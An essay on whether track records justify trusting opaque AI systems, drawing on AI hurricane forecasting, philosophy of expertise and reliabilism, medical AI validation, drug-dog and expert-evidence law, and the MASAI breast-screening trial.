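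Before Hurricane Isaias made landfall, the physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster storm further east. Isaias struck Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane on a five-step scale.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports preliminary scores from HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded in June. The scores compare *ensembles*, sets of forecasts from slightly different runs that together show a range of possible outcomes. Three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the location. The European and US physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, and their track errors were more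 than twice the five-year average. The European and US AI ensembles fell in between. DeepMind did less well on the storm's strength, which the official forecast predicted better, according to Meszaros.

A storm like Isaias is a poor basis for choosing a model, since people remember it for how sharply the models disagreed. It is stronger evidence here because the season's averages support the same conclusion.

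Several of the people who evaluate the model have also worked with its developers, which could also raise doubts about the track record. Franklin, Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez all co-authored the DeepMind paper in Nature. Hurricane specialists are few, and a company that wants to build a hurricane model would naturally ask them for help. As a safeguard, other people can repeat the calculations using the forecasts and the storms' recorded positions.

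### Good on tracks, bad on wind

ECMWF, the European weather centre, runs its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. Lowry writes that the AI model's track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's and better than the physics-based model's. But its wind forecasts were worse than a simple climatology. Anyone who had seen only the track scores would have had good reason to trust the model, and would then have badly underestimated the strongest storms.

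Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, put the average bias in 2025 at almost −29 knots. An error that size would make a typical Category 3 hurricane look like a Category 1. They attribute the bias to a grid too coarse to show a storm's inner core fully and to the way ECMWF trained the model, which led it to smooth out the strongest winds.

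Physics-based models can specialise in this way too. In 2025, ECMWF's model was close to the best at forecasting Atlantic storm tracks four and five days ahead, but its wind forecasts barely beat the baseline at three days and were worse than it at one day.

In August 2026, Maier-Gerber and colleagues published a method for correcting the model's forecasts. They left the original model unchanged and trained a second system to predict its errors from the storm's forecast track and strength and the forecast wind, temperature and humidity around it. They trained this system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. The correction reduced the bias to about −2 knots and the average error by a factor of three to around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's model. For rapidly strengthening storms, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23.

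The correction was possible because the model's errors, though large, were regular, like those of the overconfident rain forecaster C. The coarse forecast must also have contained much of the information about a storm's strength, since the second system used little else. DeepMind's model has a similar grid and predicts wind well, which suggests the training mattered more than the grid.

When Maier-Gerber and colleagues announced the correction, it applied to ECMWF's single forecast but not yet to the ensemble, which hurricane forecasters rely on more. It also had no track record in live forecasting. Lowry advised readers to stay wary of the ensemble's wind forecasts for the rest of the season.

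### What the error score leaves out

Suppose a hurricane will hit a town in two days. One model's successive forecasts put landfall 60 miles west of the town, then 60 miles east, then west again. Another model puts it 60 miles west every time. Both have an average error of 60 miles, but officials who followed the first would order an evacuation on one stretch of coast, cancel it, and order another somewhere else.

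The Hurricane Center therefore changes its forecast gradually, waiting to see whether a shift in the models is a real trend. Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much four- and five-day forecasts changed from one update to the next during 2023–25. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts changed notably less than those of the main physics-based models and the HCCA blend, and also had smaller errors. DeepMind's model was too new to be included. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its forecasts changed far more between updates.

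Some of DeepMind's lead over the official forecast may therefore exist because official forecasters avoid large changes from one forecast to the next. The error tables can't show how much, because they score each forecast separately. To find out, someone would have to smooth DeepMind's forecasts until they changed as little as the official ones, then compare the errors again.

An average error can also hide rare but important cases. *Rapid intensification*, an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, can leave people little time to prepare. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which made up about 10% of all forecasts. The Hurricane Center still scores these forecasts with the ratio that Gilbert proposed for Finley's tornadoes, which leaves out the easy successes. Over 2023–25 the official forecasts scored better than the models available in real time and predicted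 more of the episodes, so here, at least, forecasters added something that the models lacked.

### What forecasters want to know before they trust a tool

Between October 2021 and May 2022, before these models arrived, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from local National Weather Service offices for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Each forecaster first rated some 20 features of a forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it on the job. The researchers then showed each forecaster one of two AI prototypes. One predicted severe hail, and the other predicted what form a thunderstorm would take.

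At least half of the forecasters called seven features essential both for learning a tool and for using it:

- comparing its forecasts with observations
- knowing how it fails
- knowing how well its forecasts match what happens
- knowing how it compares with other tools
- being able to interact with it
- seeing the inputs behind a particular output
- knowing which variables go into it

The first four are about the track record. The other three let a forecaster see a little of how the tool works, but none of them explains how it reaches its answer. When forecasters were getting to know the tool, they cared more about how its output was derived and why it works or fails than they did when they were using it.

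The forecasters disagreed about black boxes. One said that if a model performed well, they would "latch on to it right away" without needing to know how it worked. Another said they did not trust black boxes and would not believe a tool until they understood it and had seen it in action. But the second forecaster also said that what went into a model mattered less once they trusted it, and that no published study would persuade them until they had tried the model several times. Both wanted evidence that a tool performed well, though the second also wanted to have some understanding of it and test it themselves before trusting it.

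Forecasters' reactions to the prototypes are consistent with this. Three refused to give the hail tool an initial trust rating because they knew too little about it. When the researchers supplied figures on past performance, 14 of the 16 said their trust increased, and none said it fell. A description of the AI technique raised trust for 13. The similar numbers count against the idea that forecasters care only about results.

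*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog, the last in July 2023. Some of these 29 forecasters cared little about how developers had built a tool and much more about how well it performed.

Both sets of interviews predate the current models, and the forecasters interviewed worked on local weather, not hurricanes. The prototypes gave them an extra map to consider, and none of the forecasters had to decide what to do about a model that had beaten their own office's forecasts for a whole season.

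### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is unprecedented. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the data. According to the summary of the experiment in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), an AI model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms because it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones.

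Zhang and colleagues then compared AI and physics-based models on real heat, cold and wind that broke previous records, and concluded in 2026 that the physics-based models were better, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). *Beyond the record* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The equations of atmospheric motion still apply when weather breaks a record, whereas AI models learn from only a few decades of weather.

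The training method can also make a model's forecasts too moderate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) points out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the same conditions are equally likely to produce winds of 100 or 160 knots, and the record is 140. Forecasting 130 minimises the model's expected squared error. The model will then miss every new record, even though it has learned enough to give a record a 50% chance. An ensemble with half its members near 100 and half near 160 would show that chance.

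Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts of this kind, and later work in 2026 partly reversed their conclusion. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored single forecasts by the information they contain instead of taking them at face value. By that measure, the AI models did better on record-breaking events as a whole. In October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that give probabilities with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI models were better at forecasting extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every range tested, and they missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result.

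The evidence for hurricanes is less complete. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. This is good evidence about severe storms, but not necessarily about unprecedented ones. DeepMind's model learned from records that include many very strong hurricanes, so its success with Melissa doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' concern either. The general claim that AI fails on extremes looks wrong, but it is still unclear whether today's models could forecast a hurricane well beyond anything in their training data.

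A storm can also be unusual without being strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) evaluated Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better overall than physics-based models did, but it did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Someone who knew only the average result would have chosen Pangu-Weather even for the storms where it did worse.

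### What supports the record

Wirz and colleagues note that AI weather models often still depend on physics-based systems to turn scattered observations into the starting state of the atmosphere. Forecasters can also check whether a forecast makes physical sense, as those interviewed by Cains and colleagues did with the prototypes. This check would expose an absurd forecast, but it is less help in choosing between two plausible ones, such as a storm heading for Louisiana and one heading for Florida.

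Forecasters also get a different kind of support from comparing rival models. Hogsett values the AI models partly because they make different errors from the physics-based ones, so the spread between them helps to show how uncertain a forecast is. Michael Brennan, the Hurricane Center's director, told Meszaros that his staff use a blend of the best models because every storm is difficult in its own way. But the blend relies on track records too, since HCCA combines models according to their past performance and corrects for their known biases, which doesn't require knowing their causes.

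For an ordinary track forecast, the main reason to prefer DeepMind's model is that it has been right more often. That record has to be re-established as developers change the model, and Lowry says updates to AI models can come within weeks. The record is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on a hurricane unlike past ones, so the case for keeping physics-based models and experienced forecasters is stronger there.

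Human review protects people only if forecasters can tell when the AI model is wrong. The obvious warning sign is a forecast that differs from those of the physics-based models. But the AI model's forecast for Isaias differed from theirs and was right, so a forecaster who remembers Isaias may be slower to overrule the model next time.

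## Is reliability enough to justify belief?

Before Hurricane Isaias, a mayor on the Gulf Coast would have seen that the physics-based and AI models disagreed about where it would strike. She would have had to decide which forecast to believe without being able to judge the meteorology. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the *novice/2-expert problem* and asks whether people who will never become experts can have good grounds for believing one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, credentials and other appraisals from within the field, signs of bias, and track records.

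Experts' arguments give novices limited help. Many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that novices cannot tell whether they are true, and novices also struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can look just as impressive. Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them adds no evidence beyond his own testimony. Credentials ultimately rest on agreement among experts, so a school of gurus could issue them too.

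Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation that a solar eclipse will be visible from their town on a certain date, but on that date anyone there can see whether it happens. If she has been right about many eclipses, not just a few she could have predicted by luck, the townspeople have evidence they can assess without learning any astronomy.

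This is also a reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who describes laypeople's trust in experts as blind because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman argues that laypeople may have their own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. The eclipse record is one such reason, because it supports the belief that the astronomer understands orbits even though it contains nothing about them.

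### Is it circular to argue from past success?

David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify inferences from past to future by their past success, because that argument is itself an inference from past to future. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, has no answer for someone who rejects all such inferences, but he argues that judging a method by its record is no worse than other reasoning from experience. The claim that a thermometer's readings follow the temperature is about the physical world, much like the claim that metals expand when heated, and people can test both.

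His test of a good inference is *tracking*, which means that we would not have drawn the conclusion if it had been false. Suppose someone compares a thermometer with other instruments a hundred times and finds that it agrees. If it had been unreliable, they would probably have found disagreements. Now suppose someone believes every reading and concludes from this that the thermometer has always been right. They would have concluded the same about a broken one. Lipton calls this *self-certification* and considers it worthless. The second grain adviser's record passes the test, provided the members took the prices from the market and not from him.

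Even a genuine record can be a poor guide to what comes next. Lipton notes that every minute of his life so far has been followed by another, but that is no reason to think he is immortal. Checks on an informant's past honesty are a good guide to whether he is lying now if an informant who was going to lie now would also have lied before. That is true of a habitual liar, but not of someone who tells the truth a hundred times so that people will believe the lie that matters.

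### Reliabilism and computers

According to *reliabilism*, which Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields truths, whether or not the believer can say why. He compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine and a lucky one may make equally good cups today, but only the reliable machine's owner has much reason to expect a good cup tomorrow.

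Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. A simulation may involve far more steps than any person could check, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls *epistemic opacity*. If justification required checking every step, scientists could believe very little that their simulations produced. *Computational reliabilism* requires only that the simulation be reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that it is:

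- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness, which means that differently built models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures with the techniques used
- expert knowledge

Validation and the history of techniques rely on past success, but robustness doesn't need it. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas around airports. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although their estimates of its size differed by 5–10%. This agreement is a reason to think the predicted timing doesn't depend on how the modellers represented contact between people. It is weaker evidence that the timing is right, because both models could share a mistaken assumption about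 the disease.

Unlike ordinary reliabilists, Durán and Formanek expect scientists to be able to defend how they judge a simulation reliable. A researcher who relies on a test needs grounds for trusting it, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of grounds ends. So their theory requires reasons for trusting the checks, but not an account of each step in the simulation.

Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers and users must also have built and maintained it using *reliability indicators*, which he sorts into three types.

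| Type of indicator | What people look at |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, past success or failure of the same techniques |
| Scientific practice | Whether the design draws on expert knowledge and accepted theories |
| Social scrutiny | Whether other scientists can replicate the results, and whether they accept them after debate |

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity: how often the algorithm would be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases it has not yet been used on. A track record is evidence of that propensity but can differ from it, just as a fair coin can land heads five times in a row.

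Sometimes a system has hardly any track record. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system could have no record of success with a disease that doctors had only just identified. The researchers relied instead on the biology built into the system, which linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Other scientists then objected that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted that this limited who should take it, and further tests supported their belief in the drug.

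Durán's main warning concerns a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs. About 730 of these showed people whom courts had convicted or police wanted for crimes. Given one person from each group, the network would assign the higher "criminal" score to the right one about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's score doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

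This network's record was poor, so the case is weaker evidence that a good record would be insufficient. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. Its task was also easier than it would be in the street, because 39% of the photographs showed convicted or wanted people. If a similar network correctly labelled 90% of those people and 90% of everyone else, about 85% of the people it flagged in such a collection would be convicted or wanted. In a town where only 1% of people were convicted or wanted, the figure would be about 8%.

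### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two views of when a clinician may use the output of an opaque AI system. On the *Validation View*, it is enough that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the *Explanation View*, she must also have an explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced that output. The argument for the Validation View goes roughly like this:

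1. A clinician may use a source of evidence if she has good grounds to expect that doing so will help her patients.
2. Rigorous testing on many different groups of patients can provide those grounds.
3. It can do so even when nobody knows how the thing works, as with some common medicines.
4. She may therefore use a validated system without an explanation.

Much of the view's appeal comes from the harm that rejecting it could do. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026), a critic of the view, reports Alex John London's argument that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can leave some patients' diseases undetected and put others through unnecessary tests. Explanations can also mislead. A heat map may highlight part of a lung scan without showing what about that part mattered, and Holm notes that a doctor is likely to assume it was whatever she finds suspicious.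 In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) therefore want regulators to rely on validation where explanation isn't feasible, with independent auditors and tests both before and after release. They would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable.

The argument for the Explanation View begins with the patient:

1. Doctors and patients should make many decisions together, using evidence that they can discuss.
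2. To discuss a recommendation, the doctor must be able to say why it is better for this patient than the alternatives.
3. The system's overall accuracy doesn't tell her that.
4. In these decisions, she therefore needs an explanation of the output.

Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a system recommends a double mastectomy for a patient and lists the side effects. The patient will want to know why this is likely to go better than a less drastic treatment, and being told that the system is usually right doesn't answer that question. Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough for decisions that don't call for this kind of discussion. He also thinks that a simplified explanation can be a real one, as when the ideal gas law helps people understand gases.

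The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A validated system could give the patient her chances of survival and of each side effect under every option, even if nobody knew how it calculated them. She could learn from those numbers why surgery is better for her, and weigh them by her own priorities, as the two hay farmers did. A bare ranking of treatments is much less useful, because somebody else has already decided how much a longer life is worth compared with the harm of the operation. But even with good numbers, a doctor who has noticed something unusual about her may not be able to tell whether the system took it into account.

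### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Validation often measures only the system's own accuracy, but patients are affected by the decisions people make after seeing its output. Buijsman collects experiments in which better systems did not lead to better decisions. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an 86% accurate system. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system made less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

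For this reason, Buijsman wants explanations, which could help people see when to accept an output. But he reports that the common kinds of explanation have made little or no difference to performance, while a few designed for a particular task have helped. A more direct remedy is to test the people and the system together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a team's history of outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone as one indicator that the team is reliable. They point out that a team of two poor judges could pass that test and still be inaccurate, so its absolute accuracy matters too.

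Buijsman's procedural arguments would apply even if explanations didn't improve outcomes. A woman whose insurer rejects her claim needs to know why so she can correct a mistake or argue that the rule is unfair. Someone who plans to apply for a loan needs to know what lenders look for. Buijsman draws on Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on people's need to speak up for their own interests, and on Seth Lazar, who argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate. The insurer's track record might show that most of its rejections were correct, but it wouldn't help the woman find out whether hers was.

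These arguments concern whether to use a system, and Buijsman says he makes no claim about whether believing its outputs requires an explanation. An insurer could be justified in believing that a claim is false and still be wrong to reject it without giving a reason.

He proposes giving the AI a different role. In one arrangement, an AI system approves straightforward health insurance claims and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help and can explain any rejection. In another, an AI system suggests which tests would help show whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors base their diagnosis on the results. This approach works well where people can reach the final decision on grounds of their own. It helps little where people need the opaque judgement itself, as with a three-day forecast of a hurricane's track, which no test can confirm in time for an evacuation.

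### Four objections to relying on the record

Suppose 80 of the second grain adviser's 100 calls were about wheat and 20 were about barley, and he got 79 of the wheat calls and 16 of the barley calls right. The silo is full of barley, so should the members treat him as 95% or 80% reliable? The first adviser got only 70 of her 100 calls right, but these included 27 of her 30 barley calls, so she looks better than he does on barley. Every new case belongs to many comparison classes, and an adviser's success rate can be different in each. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Ferrario and colleagues raise a version of it when they warn that a better average can hide failures in particular groups.

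A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. On barley, the gap between the two advisers is only about one standard error, so luck could easily explain it. The members can split the record into groups of similar calls, as meteorologists recommend. Choosing the groups takes some knowledge of grain markets, so they can't rely on the record alone. But giving reasons doesn't avoid the problem. A doctor who says a drug will suit a patient because of her age and healthy kidneys is also choosing a class of similar patients.

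A record also can't show that the delegate was predicting the right outcome. Even if Wu and Zhang's network had passed every further test, it would have supported beliefs about who gets convicted, not who commits crimes. These groups differ wherever police and courts treat some people more harshly than others. Rich Caruana and colleagues found a less obvious case in a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low.

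People can deal with much of this by choosing a better target, such as how patients fare when doctors follow the system's advice. They can measure that without explaining any of the system's outputs. Explanations may still help them notice that the old target was wrong. Caruana and colleagues could see the asthma pattern because they used a model that people can read. No score can determine which outcomes people ought to care about.

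Users may also fail to notice that conditions have changed. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who saw only answers relied on it as much as before. A change of place can matter as much as a change over time. Durán says that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Either the system or the doctors could have been wrong, and its American record wasn't enough to determine which.

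Continuing to score the second adviser's calls can miss a drop in his accuracy. Suppose the members will stop relying on him if he gets three or more of his next ten calls wrong. If he is still right 95% of the time, they have about a 1% chance of dropping him by mistake. But if his accuracy has fallen to 75%, they have only a 47% chance of catching it, and by then they will have lost money on several calls. If they knew what he relied on, they might find out sooner, for example by learning that the source of his shipping data had stopped covering some routes.

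All these replies assume that somebody can eventually check the answers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *cognitive islands* for fields where only an expert can recognise another expert, and which have no link to a field where outsiders could run a test. Moral and artistic judgement are plausible examples. Readers can't wait for an event that shows whether a poem is good, as townspeople can wait for an eclipse. Readers with bad taste who rely on it to choose a critic will probably choose a bad one, who will make their taste worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. Asking other critics of the same school to score the critic's past judgements would be close to what Lipton calls self-certification.

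Nguyen thinks novices on these islands are in particular danger of going wrong, but not that they are helpless. Many fields are only partly isolated. If a moral adviser keeps contradicting herself or getting the facts of a case wrong, outsiders have a reason to doubt her that doesn't depend on their own moral views. But an adviser who always gets the facts right could still have terrible moral judgement. On such questions people have to rely mainly on reasons they can assess, however imperfectly, because nobody can compile a track record to replace those reasons.

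### Explaining an output and justifying it

Someone who asks why an AI system gave an output may want to know how the system arrived at it, or why they should think it correct. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) relates this distinction to the difference between the reasons that move people to act and the reasons that make an action right. A man might give to charity to impress his neighbours, but the gift is good because it feeds people.

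Babic and colleagues argue that understanding how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. They imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates donated organs by sensible criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Because everyone could see how it reached its decisions, they would have good reason not to trust it. Patients need a justification for how it distributes the organs. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable model if they can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain how it works.

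A track record cannot explain how an output came about, since two advisers with the same 95 correct calls might have used quite different methods. It can still partly justify the output. If the second adviser predicts that the price of barley will fall, his success on similar calls is a reason to believe him, and it can replace an argument about shipping that the members could not have judged anyway. But he has also told them to sell, and whether they should depends on more than the price. If some of the barley is a rare variety that they mean to sow in the spring, they have a reason to keep it, however confident they are in his forecast.

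## How do courts, medicine and employers manage without reasons?

Long before AI, institutions relied on judgements that nobody could explain. A drug-detection dog, for example, can signal that it smells drugs but can't give reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered what kind of record a dog needs for its signal to justify searching a car.

In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and refused to allow a search. Wheetley's German shepherd, Aldo, then signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 loose pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again and Aldo signalled again, but this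 time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the first search was unlawful. It required the police to produce a log of the dog's work in the field, including the alerts after which they found nothing. Such a log might show that Aldo reacted to lingering smells or to unconscious cues from his handler. Wheetley didn't have one because he had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests, and records like that would make almost any dog look reliable.

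The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan argues that even a complete field log can mislead. If a dog ignores a car with drugs in it, the officer doesn't search and nobody discovers the mistake. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have correctly smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the drugs are. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course and a 40-hour refresher, and he practised for four hours a week. According to his training logs, he always found the drugs. Kagan held that this was enough unless Harris could cast doubt on it.

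Her argument shows that controlled tests are the better measure of a dog's ability to smell drugs. It is less convincing about how likely a search is to find anything, which depends on the base rate, as it did for the network that judged faces. Suppose that in tests a dog alerts to 95% of cars that smell of drugs and 5% of cars that don't. If only one car in 20 on the road smells of drugs, half of the dog's alerts will be false, and some of the others will be to cars that smell of drugs but contain none. A full log of the dog's alerts in the field would show much of this. Kagan's ruling lets defendants ask about a dog's field history, but they will learn little if the handler recorded only the successes.

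A controlled test can also be badly designed. Wheetley hid the drugs himself for the weekly exercises, so he could have cued Aldo without meaning to. Harris's lawyers questioned whether the training included enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are, but they raised this too late, for the first time in the Supreme Court. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had urged the Court to look for background research and national standards behind such techniques. Checking the quality of a test would then depend less on what one defendant's lawyer thought to ask.

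### Error rates in the courtroom

Courts require more of expert evidence at a trial than of a search, which needs only a fair probability of finding something. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, two families sued a drug company, claiming that its morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused their children's birth defects. Writing for the Supreme Court, Blackmun (1993) told federal judges to consider whether an expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

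The error rate is the factor closest to a track record, but it measures the method rather than the witness, and a judge weighs it along with the other factors. An expert who has usually been right but can't describe any method would still have trouble getting their testimony admitted. Under the current rules, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

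These rules clearly cover an expert who uses an AI system, but it is unclear whether they cover a witness who only pressed a button and read out the answer. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes draft Rule 707, which a committee of judges and lawyers wrote to close this gap. Anyone who offers AI output as evidence without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the same standard as expert testimony. That would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

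The committee's note on the draft also advises that when nobody can explain a system, courts should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence may overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Courts should also ask whether those studies covered circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. Under the draft, courts would therefore require reasons by default but could accept a good enough record in place of part of them.

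Public comments on an earlier version were split between people who wanted to require an expert every time and people who thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026 the committee put the rule aside for further study, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Meanwhile, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin would treat such statements as hearsay, under the rule that generally keeps witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had thought that rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

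### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors accept unexplained success more readily than judges do. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of opaque medical AI were holding it to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and still aren't certain why it works. London argued that doctors can rely on such treatments because careful trials are often better evidence than the theories meant to explain the results.

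Medical theories have a poor record of their own. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work. Some theories have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. London concludes that regulators should approve an AI system for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, whether or not anyone can explain it. This reasoning underlies the Validation View.

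But lithium also shows how much doctors use mechanisms even when they don't know the main one. They know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body and that a helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, so they measure its level in patients' blood and warn them about dehydration and common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, that can make it build up. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) likewise point out that a drug with an unknown mechanism can be dangerous in combination with others. Trials alone can't solve this, because a thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs. Knowing how the body handles each drug helps doctors guess which pairs to worry about.

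London could accept all this, since he objects to making explanation a general requirement, not to using whatever knowledge doctors have. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley replies that interpretability has medical value too, because patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors are willing to use it and understand its output. The benefit therefore depends partly on the doctors, which is another reason to test them and the system together.

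### A trial of AI in breast screening

Swedish researchers tested an AI system in the MASAI trial, the largest trial so far of AI in cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more, but it didn't explain its scores.

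The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The researchers chose it because these cancers are often more dangerous than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

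| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. It did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although the press release that ecancer carried presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI.

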